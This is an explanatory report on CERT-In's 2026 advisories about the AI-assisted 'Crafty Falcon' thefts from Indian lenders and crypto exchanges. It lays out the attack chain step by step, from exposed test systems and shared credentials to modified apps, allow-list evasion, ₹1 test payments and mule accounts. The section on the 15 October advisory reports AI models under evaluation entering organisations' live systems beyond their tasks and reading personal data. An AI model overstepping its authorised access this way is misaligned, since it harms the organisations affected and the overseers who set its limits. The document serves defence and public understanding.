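# CERT-In's November 2026 warning about AI-assisted attacks on crypto exchanges and financial firms

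## CERT-In and the financial firms it warned

On 4 November 2026 the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency that handles cyber incidents, published advisory CIAD-2026-0058. The agency warned lenders, financial technology (fintech) firms, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges that an attacker was using artificial intelligence (AI) to break into their systems, sometimes more than once, and transfer money out without authorisation. CERT-In calls the attacker Crafty Falcon, a working label that does not identify a person, group or country.

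### The agency and its legal powers

CERT-In works under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Its legal basis is section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000, which requires the central government to appoint CERT-In (Indian Kanoon, *Section 70B in The Information Technology Act, 2000*). CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) dates the appointment to a notification of 27 October 2009 and lists the agency's functions under subsection (4). CERT-In collects and circulates information on cyber incidents, forecasts them and raises alerts, takes emergency measures, coordinates the response, and issues guidelines and advisories.

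Subsection (6) lets CERT-In demand information from service providers, data centres, companies and "any other person", and give them directions. Subsection (7) sets the penalty for refusing. The older wording, in Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B(7) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, allowed up to a year in prison, a fine of up to one lakh rupees (₹100,000), or both. The law firm Trilegal (2023) reported an increase in the maximum fine to ₹1 crore (₹10 million).

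CERT-In does most of its work without compelling anyone to act. According to *CERT-In* (2026), a background paper from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB), the agency issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories in 2025. It also ran 122 drills and exercises with about 1,570 organisations, and kept a list of 231 approved security auditors, who did most of their audits in finance, energy and transport. It therefore issues advisories fairly selectively, at a little more than one a week compared with about four alerts a day.

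The government's figures for the incidents are less reliable. PIB put the 2025 total at more than 29.44 lakh (2.94 million), while Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026) reported a later ministry count of about 24 lakh. The two counts differ by about half a million, which is reason enough not to rely on either.

The Computer Security Incident Response Team for the Financial Sector (CSIRT-Fin) is part of CERT-In. It coordinates the response to attacks on banks, insurers and other financial companies, shares information among them, and gives them guidance. *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026) calls this team CERT-Fin and attributes the account of Crafty Falcon's methods to it.

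The Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) is part of a different ministry, Home Affairs, and handles the same thefts as crimes. It coordinates action against cybercrime and warns both companies and the public. Telecomlive's *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* describes a notice about faked videos that defeat the face checks in banking apps. EtherWorld's *India’s Cybercrime Unit Warns of Rising Trust Wallet Scams* describes another, issued after complaints on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal about sham verification pages that drain cryptocurrency wallets. Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* reported that I4C, alongside CERT-In, also warned banks, NBFCs (lenders and other financial firms without a bank licence) and fintech firms about the AI-driven payment attacks.

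### Advice, restricted advice and orders

CERT-In posts its advisories publicly on its website, so attackers can read them too. Each has a number, an issue date, a severity rating, and a description of the threat. CERT-In's *Advisories* includes CIAD-2026-0049 of 15 October 2026, rated "Critical", which deals with incidents in which the intruder was an AI system. The Crafty Falcon advisory also came with a long list of recommended measures, but these are only advice. The penalty in subsection (7) is for defying a direction or withholding information, so it does not apply to a firm that merely ignores an advisory.

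A restricted advisory goes only to chosen recipients. CERT-In sent one in early October to some of the firms that later reported new attacks, according to Poireault; Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) dates the earlier warning to 9 October. Limited circulation lets the agency describe a weakness to the firms that have it without revealing it to potential attackers. But outsiders cannot compare what the firms learned with what they then did about it, which makes it harder to judge later how much the firms are to blame for a second break-in.

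A binding direction is an order under subsection (6). The main ones are the Directions CERT-In issued on 28 April 2022. They require companies to synchronise computer clocks with approved time servers, keep system logs for 180 days within Indian jurisdiction, name a contact person, and report incidents. CERT-In can also order a particular company to act or hand over information by a fixed time, in near-real time if necessary, and treats a missed deadline as non-compliance.

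CERT-In's advice can be hard to tell apart from its orders. On the same day as the Crafty Falcon advisory, it released guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) reported that firms "must" classify their systems by risk, keep logs and report AI-related incidents. But Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) pointed out that CERT-In had given no legal provision for the guidelines, no start date and no consequence for ignoring them. Some of the duties in the guidelines are already binding under the 2022 Directions, but it is unclear whether the rest are.

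### The six-hour reporting duty

The 2022 Directions still require every service provider, intermediary, data centre, company and government organisation to report certain incidents to CERT-In within six hours of noticing them or being told about them.

The list of reportable incidents has twenty entries. Several closely match the November campaign: unauthorised access to systems or data, attacks on digital payment systems, malicious mobile apps, suspicious activity in cloud systems, and attacks on virtual asset exchanges and custodian wallets (wallets a company holds for its customers). The last entry covers only attacks on AI systems. If someone uses AI to steal from a lender, the lender has to report the theft because of what the thief attacked, regardless of the tools used.

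The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, recently revised its rules for non-bank payment operators, such as payment aggregators, card networks and issuers of prepaid wallets. Business Standard's *RBI's 6-hour reporting rule could help curb cyber threats, frauds* (2026) explains that these operators must notify both the RBI and CERT-In. They must tell the RBI about cyberattacks, critical outages and settlement delays within six hours of detection, and report cybersecurity incidents to CERT-In within six hours as well. Such overlapping duties are common in India. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, lists further requirements from the securities, insurance and power regulators.

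Both deadlines run from when the firm notices an incident, which is their weak point. In its October advisory on AI intruders, CERT-In found that the affected organisations had been unable to detect the unauthorised access on their own. It also estimated that in a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations, AI tools had cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. A firm could therefore meet the deadline and still report the attack after the money was gone.

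The Directions are more useful for reconstructing events afterwards. Besides the 180 days of logs, companies that exchange or store virtual assets must keep customers' identity documents and transaction records for five years. The records must be detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct individual transfers, including the parties, their IP addresses, the time and the amount. Whalesbook's *India's FIU-IND Tightens Crypto Rules, Mandates Cybersecurity Audits* adds that these companies need a certificate from a CERT-In-approved auditor, who examines, among other things, how they protect their wallets and what risks their suppliers pose.

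### How the firms move money

Poireault and Deccan Chronicle both report that the November warning covered non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), including digital lending platforms, along with fintech firms, payment aggregators, payment service providers and cryptocurrency exchanges. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) adds banks, and reports that they too were still suffering successful intrusions. The two groups are hard to separate because non-banks generally pay out through bank accounts.

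All these businesses depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. A food delivery app, for example, usually gets its map from a mapping company's computers through an API. A payment API works the same way, except that the request is to transfer money.

An NBFC lends or offers other financial services without a bank licence, and a digital lender lends through an app or website. If a customer applies for ₹20,000 on a Sunday night, the lender's software checks her identity and credit record, approves the loan and calls a disbursement API, which lets a firm's programs send loans or other payments automatically. A bank's computers accept the instruction and the money reaches her account shortly afterwards, quite possibly without any employee of the lender or the bank looking at the transaction.

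"Fintech firm" is a looser term that refers to a company selling financial services mainly as software. A typical example is an app for paying household bills. When the user taps a button, the firm sends her instruction to a bank or payment company through an API.

A payment aggregator collects payments for merchants and then settles with them by passing the money on. If a shoe shop makes 300 online sales in a day, the aggregator collects the 300 payments and later sends the shop a single sum, minus its fee. The aggregator's software starts that transfer through a settlement API. "Payment service provider" is a broader term for companies that collect or send payments for others. For example, an employer might upload a list of 500 salaries for the provider's software to pay.

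Customers who buy bitcoin on a cryptocurrency exchange usually leave it there, in wallets that the exchange controls, and the exchange records who owns what in an internal ledger. When a customer asks to withdraw, the exchange's software authorises a transfer and submits it to the blockchain, the shared record of all transactions in that currency. No bank handles the transfer, and nobody can simply reverse it once the network has confirmed it.

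In each of these businesses, software releases the money because there are too many payments for staff to approve each one. According to PIB, the Unified Payments Interface, India's main system for instant payments by phone, processed more than 21 billion transactions in December 2025. That is about 7,800 a second. Staff can examine only the few payments that look odd, so a thief who gets a firm's systems to accept a false instruction may not need to deceive a customer or bribe an employee.

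### Test systems, tokens, agents and keys

A firm normally runs its payment software in more than one place. The production environment is the live system, which handles real customers and money. A test environment is a copy for development or acceptance testing, where a programmer might send an imaginary loan to an imaginary borrower to see whether a new feature works. Firms should keep the two apart. They often protect the test copy less carefully because they assume it contains nothing worth stealing, which is wrong if it contains a password or a network connection that also works on the live system.

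It may contain an access token, a string of characters that a program presents to show that it has permission to use an API. Like a hotel key card, a token works for whoever holds it until it expires. A lender's app might receive a token when a customer logs in and attach it to every request that follows. If a thief copies the token, the receiving system may have no way to tell the thief's requests from the app's.

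Companies look for such weaknesses through penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. A bank might hire a team to try to reach its payment system from the public internet. PIB lists penetration tests among the checks that CERT-In promotes for government and other critical systems. Criminals can use the same tools without modifying them.

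AI now does some of this work. CERT-In defines an AI agent as a software system that can plan its own work, issue commands, use tools and act on the internet over long periods. Someone could give an agent the address of a company's website and the goal of finding a way in. The agent would list the pages, try a likely weakness, read the error message and choose its next attempt, with no person directing each step. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets such agents run security tests or attacks, often with several working in parallel. CERT-In uses the term in a 20 November entry in its *Advisories*, where it also reports payment fraud at companies outside the financial sector.

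Hindustan Times' *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers* (2026) reported that the rupees stolen from firms went to mule accounts at various banks and moved on quickly through IMPS and NEFT, two Indian systems for transfers between bank accounts. A mule account is a bank account that receives stolen money and passes it on; its holder may be a student who rents it out for a small fee. IMPS is faster than NEFT and works within moments at any hour, which leaves banks very little time to freeze the money.

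Thieves who obtain a wallet key, the secret number that authorises transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet, do not need a mule account, at least at first. They can send the contents to a wallet of their own, and the network will treat the transfer as valid. Some people keep their own keys, as users of the Trust Wallet app do, according to EtherWorld. Customers who leave their coins on an exchange rely on the exchange to guard the keys.

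Crypto exchanges commonly split their holdings between hot and cold wallets. An exchange keeps the key to a hot wallet on an internet-connected system so that software can pay withdrawals immediately. It keeps the key to a cold wallet offline, perhaps on a device in a safe, and someone has to fetch it before any coins can move. An exchange with ₹100 crore of customers' coins might keep ₹5 crore in hot wallets for the day's withdrawals and the rest in cold wallets. An intruder who took over its servers could then reach the ₹5 crore directly, but would need another trick or an employee's mistake to reach the other ₹95 crore.

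## The warnings issued between April and November 2026

Indian authorities issued at least seven warnings between April and November 2026 about AI-assisted attacks, thefts from payment systems, or both. The Crafty Falcon advisory came late in this series. The early warnings gave general advice about what new AI models could do. From October, CERT-In also wrote about attacks that had already succeeded against Indian firms.

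| Date (2026) | Warning | Subject | Circulation | Severity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April | CIAD-2026-0020 | Cyber risks from frontier AI | Public | High |
| 25 May | Blueprint | General defences against AI-assisted attacks | Public | None (guidance document) |
| 9 October | CIAD-2026-0046 | Theft through payment APIs | Very probably restricted | Not reported |
| 15 October | CIAD-2026-0049 | AI agents as attackers | Public | Critical |
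| 4 November | CIAD-2026-0058 | Crafty Falcon | Public | Probably Critical |
| Reported 4 November | I4C advisory, issued with CERT-In | AI-driven theft from financial firms | Sent to financial institutions, described in the press | Not reported |
| 20 November | CIAD-2026-0062 | Payment fraud and AI-driven intrusions across sectors | Public | Critical |

CERT-In uses the same CIAD number series for AI warnings and ordinary software notices. For example, CIAD-2026-0059 is a notice about vulnerabilities in Microsoft products, according to *Latest Alerts*, a list of CERT-In notices from the engineering institute IIT Jodhpur. A gap between the numbers of two AI warnings therefore does not indicate an undisclosed AI warning.

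### General warnings in April and May

CIAD-2026-0020 concerned "frontier AI", the most capable models available at the time. Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026) reported CERT-In's view that such models could find software vulnerabilities on their own, write code to exploit them, scout targets and run multi-stage attacks with very little human help. The headline linked the advisory to concerns about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. Mondaq's legal newsletter, *Data Privacy AI and Technology Newsletter* (2026), included the advisory in its roundup of Indian regulation, alongside new rules on telecoms and digital payments.

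A month later CERT-In addressed the concern in a 38-page guide, *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026). Its central argument is that how long a company leaves a flaw open now matters more, because AI shortens the time an attacker needs to find and exploit an exposed service, a weak login or an insecure API. A firm that tests its systems every January and repairs the faults by April might once have avoided an attack. CERT-In told organisations to look for exposed systems continuously rather than rely solely on such periodic checks.

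CERT-In also expected AI to let people with little training launch sophisticated attacks at scale. It was less certain about attacks that run without human direction, calling them a growing possibility. Its advice rests on twelve principles. One is to assume an intruder will get in and prepare to detect and contain the breach. Another is to automate security work but keep human approval for critical actions.

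Much of this fits what happened to the lenders later in the year. But the Blueprint covers every sector, and it lists insecure APIs and financial fraud among dozens of other dangers, including faked videos, theft of AI models and attacks on industrial equipment. A lender that read it in May would have had no particular reason to start with the software that pays out its loans.

### A narrower warning about payment APIs

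CERT-In gave lenders that reason on 9 October in advisory CIAD-2026-0046. Business Standard's *Cert-In warns banks, fintech firms of AI-driven fund transfer fraud* (2026) gives the advisory's title as "Threat Actors Exploiting Payment and Disbursement APIs for Unauthorised Fund Transfers in BFSI Entities". BFSI stands for banking, financial services and insurance. The advisory's title identifies the APIs as the weak point and does not mention AI.

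CERT-In very probably restricted this warning, CIAD-2026-0046, although the evidence is indirect. The warning matches, in both subject and timing, the restricted advisory that Poireault dates to early October. In a passage of the November advisory quoted by Business Standard, CERT-In also refers to "the earlier restricted advisories", so it may have restricted others too.

Lenders that received the warning could check their disbursement systems first. Because CERT-In had restricted its distribution, other lenders still had only the general advice from the spring, although the thefts were already under way.

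### Stray test agents and criminals

On 15 October CERT-In published CIAD-2026-0049, an advisory on break-ins by AI agents, which it rated Critical. In some cases, an AI company was testing its own model when the model strayed into someone else's systems. In others, criminals had directed the agent to break in.

AI companies run evaluations to find out what a model can do, and sometimes give the model internet access. CERT-In reported that several AI providers had disclosed that their models reached the live systems of Indian organisations during these evaluations and went beyond what their tasks authorised. The models read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in using credentials and connection settings exposed in application configurations, public code repositories and cloud accounts with loose permissions. For example, an agent trying to complete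 a test exercise could find a database password that a programmer forgot to remove from code posted online, try it, and gain access to a real company's customer records.

None of the organisations noticed these cases. CERT-In learned of them because the AI companies found them in internal reviews and chose to disclose them, so there may well be others that no company has found or reported.

Anthropic made a disclosure of this type in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, usually by getting around a restriction. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The disclosure does not establish that Anthropic was one of the providers that contacted CERT-In.

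CERT-In found the criminal cases through forensic analysis and threat hunting (searching for intruders that nobody has yet reported). It observed a financially motivated campaign against Indian organisations in which the attackers used open-source agentic tools, originally meant for security testing, to scout their targets and break in. CERT-In also saw many copies of these tools running in multiple countries and found that people were rebranding them.

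Only the criminal cases belong to the campaign against lenders and crypto exchanges. The others involved test agents that AI companies failed to contain. CERT-In described these agents reading records but did not mention stolen money. Counting both kinds of case together would make the criminal campaign look larger than it was. It would also obscure the need for different remedies, since an AI company can tighten its own tests but cannot recall a free tool that thieves have already copied.

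CERT-In still had good reason to cover both sorts of agent in one advisory, because both got in through ordinary security failures. It called the underlying weaknesses "conventional" in all the AI-driven incidents it had recently observed, and Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) also stressed that the gaps were old and well known. In the cases that AI companies disclosed, agents on separate operations worked out and used the same exposed credential more than once. A criminal's agent could presumably find a password that a company's test agent can find.

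CERT-In had not yet named the attackers, but its description fits the attacker it named three weeks later. The motive was money, the tools were public, and victims that had made incomplete repairs suffered new and larger attacks within days. This was very likely the same campaign. Outsiders would have had trouble connecting it with the payment thefts in October because the advisory about AI agents was public but the one about payment APIs apparently was not.

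### Crafty Falcon by name

CERT-In connected the two publicly on Wednesday 4 November. Business Standard describes CIAD-2026-0058 as an update to the payment-API warning of 9 October, but AI-assisted attacks were now a main part of it. The agency warned that the attackers favoured holidays and weekends, and Diwali, one of India's biggest holidays, fell that Sunday.

The name Crafty Falcon was new, and the press has used it in different ways. Poireault uses it for a previously undocumented threat actor, meaning a person or group behind attacks. IANS uses it for the campaign, and Deccan Chronicle put "AI Cyber Gang" in its headline. A campaign can have several unconnected participants, while "gang" implies that they know each other. The name helps CERT-In compare reports if, for example, a lender in Mumbai and an exchange in Bengaluru both suspect a Crafty Falcon intrusion. But the shared label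 is not evidence that the same people carried out both, especially when the tools are free to download.

The advisory also named cryptocurrency exchanges among the targets, whereas the October title referred only to banking, financial services and insurance. A warning about payment APIs mainly concerns firms that send rupees through banks, so an exchange could have read it and concluded that its coins were safe. In November CERT-In warned that the attacker was also stealing wallet keys.

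CERT-In also named specific AI tools. Poireault lists ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn, and Business Standard adds PentAGI. The two lists overlap somewhat, since Poireault explains that ARTEX builds on PentAGI. Security teams can use the names to look for specific signs, such as a known tool's traces in a server log. The names are less useful against a copy that someone has altered and rebranded, a practice CERT-In had already described in October.

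In November, CERT-In called the threat "active and ongoing", according to Business Standard, and reported that CSIRT-Fin, its team for the financial sector, was still hearing of successful attacks. Some victims had received a restricted advisory and made repairs before attackers got in again. CERT-In already knew in October that firms with incomplete repairs were being attacked a second time. Direct warnings to firms had not always prevented a second attack, which may be why the agency described the methods publicly in November.

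The November advisory's official severity rating is slightly uncertain. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, calls it a "critical advisory", but the journalist may not have been referring to CERT-In's scale. A critical rating would be consistent with the advisories before and after it, on 15 October and 20 November.

### The I4C advisory

On the same day, 4 November, Ranjan (2026) reported a second warning in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*. The National Cybercrime Threat Analysis Unit, part of I4C, had issued an advisory to financial institutions jointly with CERT-In, according to Ranjan. The agencies may have sent the advisory before the article appeared.

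This advisory dealt more with the money and the evidence. It reported unauthorised transactions of several crore rupees (tens of millions) in individual cases. It also warned that the attackers deleted transaction records afterwards, which makes it harder for investigators to reconstruct a theft and recover the money. It identified customer complaint systems as a way in that a bank's security staff might overlook.

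For defences, the two agencies mostly referred institutions to CERT-In's existing guidance. Ranjan reports that they asked firms to align their controls with the May Blueprint and urgently carry out the measures in CERT-In's "critical-severity" advisories. CERT-In had rated the 15 October advisory Critical, and the plural "advisories" implies that at least one other had the same rating, quite possibly the payment-API warning, the Crafty Falcon advisory, or both.

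### Payment fraud beyond finance

On 20 November CERT-In issued another Critical advisory, CIAD-2026-0062, about organisations outside the financial sector. CERT-In had received reports of unauthorised payments at technology companies that support government-linked payment processes and at platforms that pay vendors or business partners.

The thieves also used a different method, altering the business records or approval arrangements that determine who gets paid rather than relying only on direct attacks on a payment API. For example, a company might owe a caterer ₹4 lakh (₹400,000). An intruder replaces the caterer's bank account number in the supplier file with that of a mule account. The accounts department checks the genuine invoice, a manager approves it, and the company's own software sends the money to the thief. CERT-In therefore advised organisations to verify the records behind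 a payment and the authority for it, as well as the payment request.

In the same advisory, CERT-In reported that its threat hunters had found attackers using agentic offensive frameworks, the AI-driven attack software it had warned of in October, against a much wider range of targets. These included businesses, government bodies, universities and research institutions. Attackers were using the frameworks to search for exposed systems and to prepare exploits quickly, partly by studying software updates. From the changes in an update, an attacker can work out what was wrong with the old version, which many organisations will still be running.

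CERT-In said it found these intrusions through "separate threat-hunting activities", and its account of the altered payment records does not mention AI. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) nonetheless reported that criminals were using AI-powered tools to manipulate payment workflows. They may have done so in some cases, but CERT-In's description does not establish it. The agency also did not attribute the payment fraud or the wider intrusions to Crafty Falcon when it introduced them, although it did refer to its earlier advisories. The November warnings are therefore weak evidence that the attacker who robbed the lenders and exchanges had moved on to other industries.

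## How attackers went from exposed test systems to unauthorised payments

The thieves behind the Crafty Falcon campaign usually started at a test system and worked towards the software that pays out money. Poireault's summary of the November advisory lists the typical steps in between, though a particular theft may have skipped some. IANS reports most of the same methods but includes cloud systems among the entry points, whereas Poireault mentions them later, so the order of the middle steps is less certain than the beginning and the end.

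### Test systems and newly published flaws

According to Poireault, attackers entered testing, staging and user acceptance testing environments from the internet. A staging environment is a close copy of the live system, used for final tests before release. In user acceptance testing, the people who will use a new feature, such as loan officers, check that it does what they need.

Firms can have sensible reasons for making these systems reachable from outside, such as letting a contractor log in remotely or a partner bank try a payment feature before launch. They may rely on keeping the address unpublished, but this offers little protection because attackers can scan huge numbers of internet addresses automatically. A staging copy is especially useful to thieves because it behaves much like the live system, and they can practise on it without setting off the live system's alarms.

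The attackers also got in through newly published flaws. A software maker often announces a vulnerability when it releases the fix, and anyone who reads the announcement can look for customers who have not installed the fix. Crafty Falcon exploited such flaws as soon as they became public, according to Poireault. A lender that installs updates once a month can remain exposed for up to a month after a fix is released, which was already risky before AI tools sped up attackers' work.

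Some of these flaws involved file uploads. For example, a badly protected website that asks borrowers for a photo of a payslip may also accept a program and run it. Other flaws involved deserialization, in which software rebuilds data it has received into a form it can use. Faulty software may run instructions that an attacker has hidden in that data. Attackers used both kinds of flaw to plant web shells, small programs that let them control a web server remotely.

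I4C's advisory lists unpatched software and misconfigured internet-facing servers as entry points, according to Free Press Journal. IANS adds stolen credentials, which let attackers log in without exploiting a software flaw.

### From the test copy to the live system

The attackers got beyond the test systems because these shared credentials, authentication tokens or network paths with production systems. If the test environment had been properly isolated, the break-in should have caused the firm only some embarrassment and a few days' work.

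A programmer in a hurry might give the test database the same password as the live one. Both systems might also accept the same access tokens, so that a token issued for an imaginary borrower in the test system works in the live one. Or a firm might leave a network connection open so that the test copy can fetch realistic data every night, and an intruder can use that connection to get from the test system into the live one.

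The victims had assumed that their test and live systems were separate. The two systems may well have had separate servers, web addresses and teams, but one shared password was enough to let attackers move from test to live. The live system would have recorded little that looked wrong, because the attackers' activity would have appeared as a login with the correct password or a company server opening a connection it had opened many times before.

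### Requests from a familiar app and a trusted address

The attackers then studied the firm's application code. Poireault describes this as reverse engineering, which means taking a finished program apart to work out how it functions. Anyone can download a lender's mobile app and do this. The code on the lender's servers is harder to get, but an intruder already inside may be able to copy it.

The code shows which requests the app sends to the firm's APIs, in what order, and which checks run on the customer's phone. Suppose an app lets a customer borrow up to ₹50,000 and disables the button for any larger amount. If the lender's server does not repeat the check, someone who controls the app can request more.

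Crafty Falcon altered the victims' app packages (the files that install an app) and used the modified versions to send unauthorised API calls. This bypassed controls based on the assumption that only the genuine app would contact the API. The victims were trusting an app that runs on other people's devices, where they have very little control over how it is changed.

Many firms also check where a request comes from. They keep an allow-list of internet addresses from which their servers will accept connections. It might include the addresses of a partner bank and the firm's own offices, but it would not include the address of a thief's computer.

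The attackers got past these lists by sending their traffic through outside services that the firms already trusted. Poireault's examples are content-acceleration services, which fetch a website's pages and deliver them to visitors faster, and app stores' review systems, which may fetch links from an app to inspect them. Blocking these services might slow a firm's pages or cause its app to fail review.

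But any internet user can tell these shared services to fetch any URL, and the request then reaches the firm from an IP address on its allow-list. The firm had assumed that requests from a trusted address came from a trusted sender, but the address only identified the machine that delivered them.

Neither control shows whether a payment is due. A lender could confirm that a request has the right format and comes from an approved address and still not know whether the recipient has a loan.

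### Orders through the cloud

Many financial firms rent servers from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud providers offer management services that can send a command to all of a firm's servers at once, so an administrator doesn't have to log in to each one to install an update. They also offer "serverless" computing, in which the customer supplies code and the provider runs it when needed, on machines the provider manages.

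Poireault reports that Crafty Falcon abused both, and names Amazon's AWS Systems Manager and Lambda. The attackers used such services to run commands and place malicious files on victims' systems. Poireault does not report a flaw in the services. Anyone with the right permissions can use a management service, and the attackers presumably had credentials with those permissions.

The attackers' activity looked like maintenance. If an administrator sends 200 commands a week through Systems Manager, an intruder's three commands appear in the same log and format. Security software that looks for unfamiliar programs may find nothing, because the commands come from a program the firm uses every day. It was wrong to assume that anyone sending commands through the management system must be an administrator.

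### One rupee first

Before attempting a large transfer, the attackers sent a tiny one, often of ₹1. Business Today reported this detail in *AI hackers use ₹1 test transactions to move bigger sums* (2026). If the small payment arrives, the attackers know that the live system accepts their request, the bank carries it out, and the receiving account works. If it fails, it costs them almost nothing and may attract no attention.

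Such payments are also common in legitimate business. Indian lenders often send ₹1 to a new customer's bank account to confirm that the account exists and belongs to her, so a thief's ₹1 payment can be hard to spot among hundreds of genuine ones. A firm that sets its fraud alerts by amount, because large payments reasonably seem riskiest, would miss a ₹1 payment that may be its last warning.

The attackers then moved larger sums, using false instructions that depended on the victim's business. A thief has to make it appear that a loan is due to misuse a lender's disbursement API, or that a shop is owed money to misuse a payment aggregator's settlement API. If an aggregator is holding ₹2 crore collected for 600 shops, a few false settlements could send part of it to accounts that don't belong to any of those shops.

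Poireault reports that the attackers exploited or abused aggregators' merchant-settlement APIs "to move funds". That could plausibly mean either stealing from the aggregators or using them to pass on money from other victims. A transfer that looks like a shop's takings would disguise money stolen elsewhere fairly well.

### Mule accounts and the onward transfers

The details of what happened to the rupees come mainly from I4C's advisory, not the Crafty Falcon one. I4C's advisory describes AI-assisted thefts through the same kinds of payment API at the same kinds of firm, so it very likely describes the same campaign, at least in large part.

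Spreading the money across mule accounts at several banks prevents any one bank from seeing the whole theft. If ₹3 crore goes to accounts at 12 banks, each bank sees only its own share, on average ₹25 lakh (₹2.5 million). The victim or the police have to contact all 12 banks to stop the money, and by then the mules may have moved it to other banks.

IMPS and NEFT, which carried the money onward, both run day and night but suit different sums:

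- **Immediate Payment Service (IMPS)** is the faster of the two, but its normal limit is ₹5 lakh per transfer, so a thief with a large sum has to split it.
- **National Electronic Funds Transfer (NEFT)** collects payments into batches and settles a batch every half hour. The central bank sets no general upper limit, so one transfer can carry a much larger sum.

Banks have trouble stopping these onward transfers because they look valid too. The mule, or someone using the mule's login, instructs the bank to send money from the mule's own account, so there is no forged signature or stolen card to detect. The bank would have to notice that an account which normally holds ₹4,000 has received ₹20 lakh and is being emptied within minutes, and act before the last transfer.

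I4C also reported that the attackers deleted records, which only partly hides a theft. An intruder in a lender's systems can erase the lender's copy of a payment but not the copies at the banks that sent and received it, so investigators can usually recover the basic facts. Deletion mostly delays discovery, because a lender whose own records look normal has no reason to call its bank.

### Why weekends and holidays

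CERT-In concluded that the attackers preferred weekends and holidays because they wanted to delay detection and response. IMPS and NEFT process payments on Sundays, when most of the staff who would query a strange payment are off. A lender might have eight people watching its systems on a Wednesday afternoon but only one on a holiday, and that person may be unable to reach a manager who can suspend payouts.

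The delay also matters at banks. An employee who could freeze a mule account on a weekday morning may be at home, and a fraud team with half its usual staff will take longer to work through its alerts.

The attackers probably do prefer quiet periods, since they lose nothing by waiting for the weekend. But some of the pattern could come from which attacks succeed. An attempt during working hours is more likely to fail before any money moves, and the victim may never connect it to the campaign.

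### An invented example

The following case is invented. Example Finance makes about 4,000 loans a day through its app, averaging ₹25,000 each, for a total of ₹10 crore a day. Its software can pay out up to ₹2 lakh without a person's approval. Monday is a public holiday, so on Friday the finance team puts ₹40 crore into the payout account, enough for three days of loans with some to spare.

| Time | What the lender's systems record | Why nothing stops it |
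|---|---|---|
| Friday, 11.40 p.m. | A programmer's account logs in to the test server | The password is correct and nobody monitors the test server |
| Saturday, 2.15 a.m. | The live system issues an access token to the same account | The test and live systems share the password |
| Sunday, 12.50 a.m. | The payout API sends ₹1 to a bank account | The lender sends hundreds of ₹1 payments to verify accounts |
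| Sunday, 1.00 to 3.30 a.m. | The payout API sends 300 payments of ₹1.9 lakh each | Every payment is below the ₹2 lakh limit |
| Sunday, 3.40 a.m. | A cloud management command runs on the payout database | Administrators use the same tool every day |

The 300 payments add up to ₹5.7 crore. For each one, the payout API checks that the token is valid, that the request comes from an address on the allow-list, that it has the format the app uses, and that the amount is within the limit. The requests pass all four checks, partly because the thieves copied the format from the app's code and sent the requests through a trusted outside service. The bank then pays, because the instruction comes through the lender's usual channel and the account has plenty of money.

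Even the pace looks normal, since the thieves send two payments a minute and the lender averages nearly three a minute over a full day. The payments look suspicious only when someone considers them together. All 300 go to 30 bank accounts, ten to each, and hardly any real borrower takes out ten loans in one night. None of them has a loan application behind it, either. But Example Finance's software examines each request separately and treats every payout request from the app as backed by an approved loan.

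Each mule account receives ₹19 lakh. Its holder can send that on in four IMPS transfers, so the money could be in 120 more accounts before dawn. The command at 3.40 a.m. deletes the 301 payments from the lender's database. The payout account still has enough for the weekend's real loans, so no customer complains.

On Tuesday at 10.30 a.m. an accountant compares the bank statement with the loan records and finds 301 payments that the lender has no record of making, the last of them sent 55 hours earlier. The six-hour deadline for reporting the theft to CERT-In starts from this discovery.

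### Altered records and approvals

A lender could have caught those payments by checking that each request had an approved loan behind it. The method CERT-In described in its 20 November advisory would also defeat that check, because the attackers changed the records the check relies on.

CERT-In also reported changes to "approval relationships", which determine who may authorise a payment. Suppose a technology company handles payments for a state housing scheme. A clerk enters each payment and a district officer approves it. An intruder edits the list of approvers, replacing the officer's account with one he controls. He enters a payment of ₹8 lakh to a builder who does not exist and approves it from the account he added, and the company's software sends the money.

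Every check at the API would pass because the request comes from the company's own software, on its own server, with its own token. Unlike in the lender's case, the intruder doesn't need an altered app or a borrowed address. Someone on the list of approvers has also approved the payment. To discover the fraud, the company would have to find out who changed the list and whether they had permission, and the payment request doesn't contain that information.

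CERT-In found that the attackers exploited gaps in how organisations verified, reconciled and reviewed changes to these records. Many companies control payments more tightly than the data behind them. A payment of ₹8 lakh may need two signatures, while a junior employee can change a supplier's bank details or an approver's name in a minute. This is reasonable if the people with access are honest and the only danger is a typing mistake, but much less so when an intruder can log in as one of them.

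Service providers ran some of the affected workflows for other organisations. The client may assume that its provider has checked a payment because the provider processed it in the usual way, while the provider may assume that the client has checked it because the client's records appear to support it.

IANS presented the altered records as a shift away from attacks on payment APIs. CERT-In did not make that claim. Because its cases were outside the financial sector, they do not show that thieves had stopped attacking lenders' APIs.

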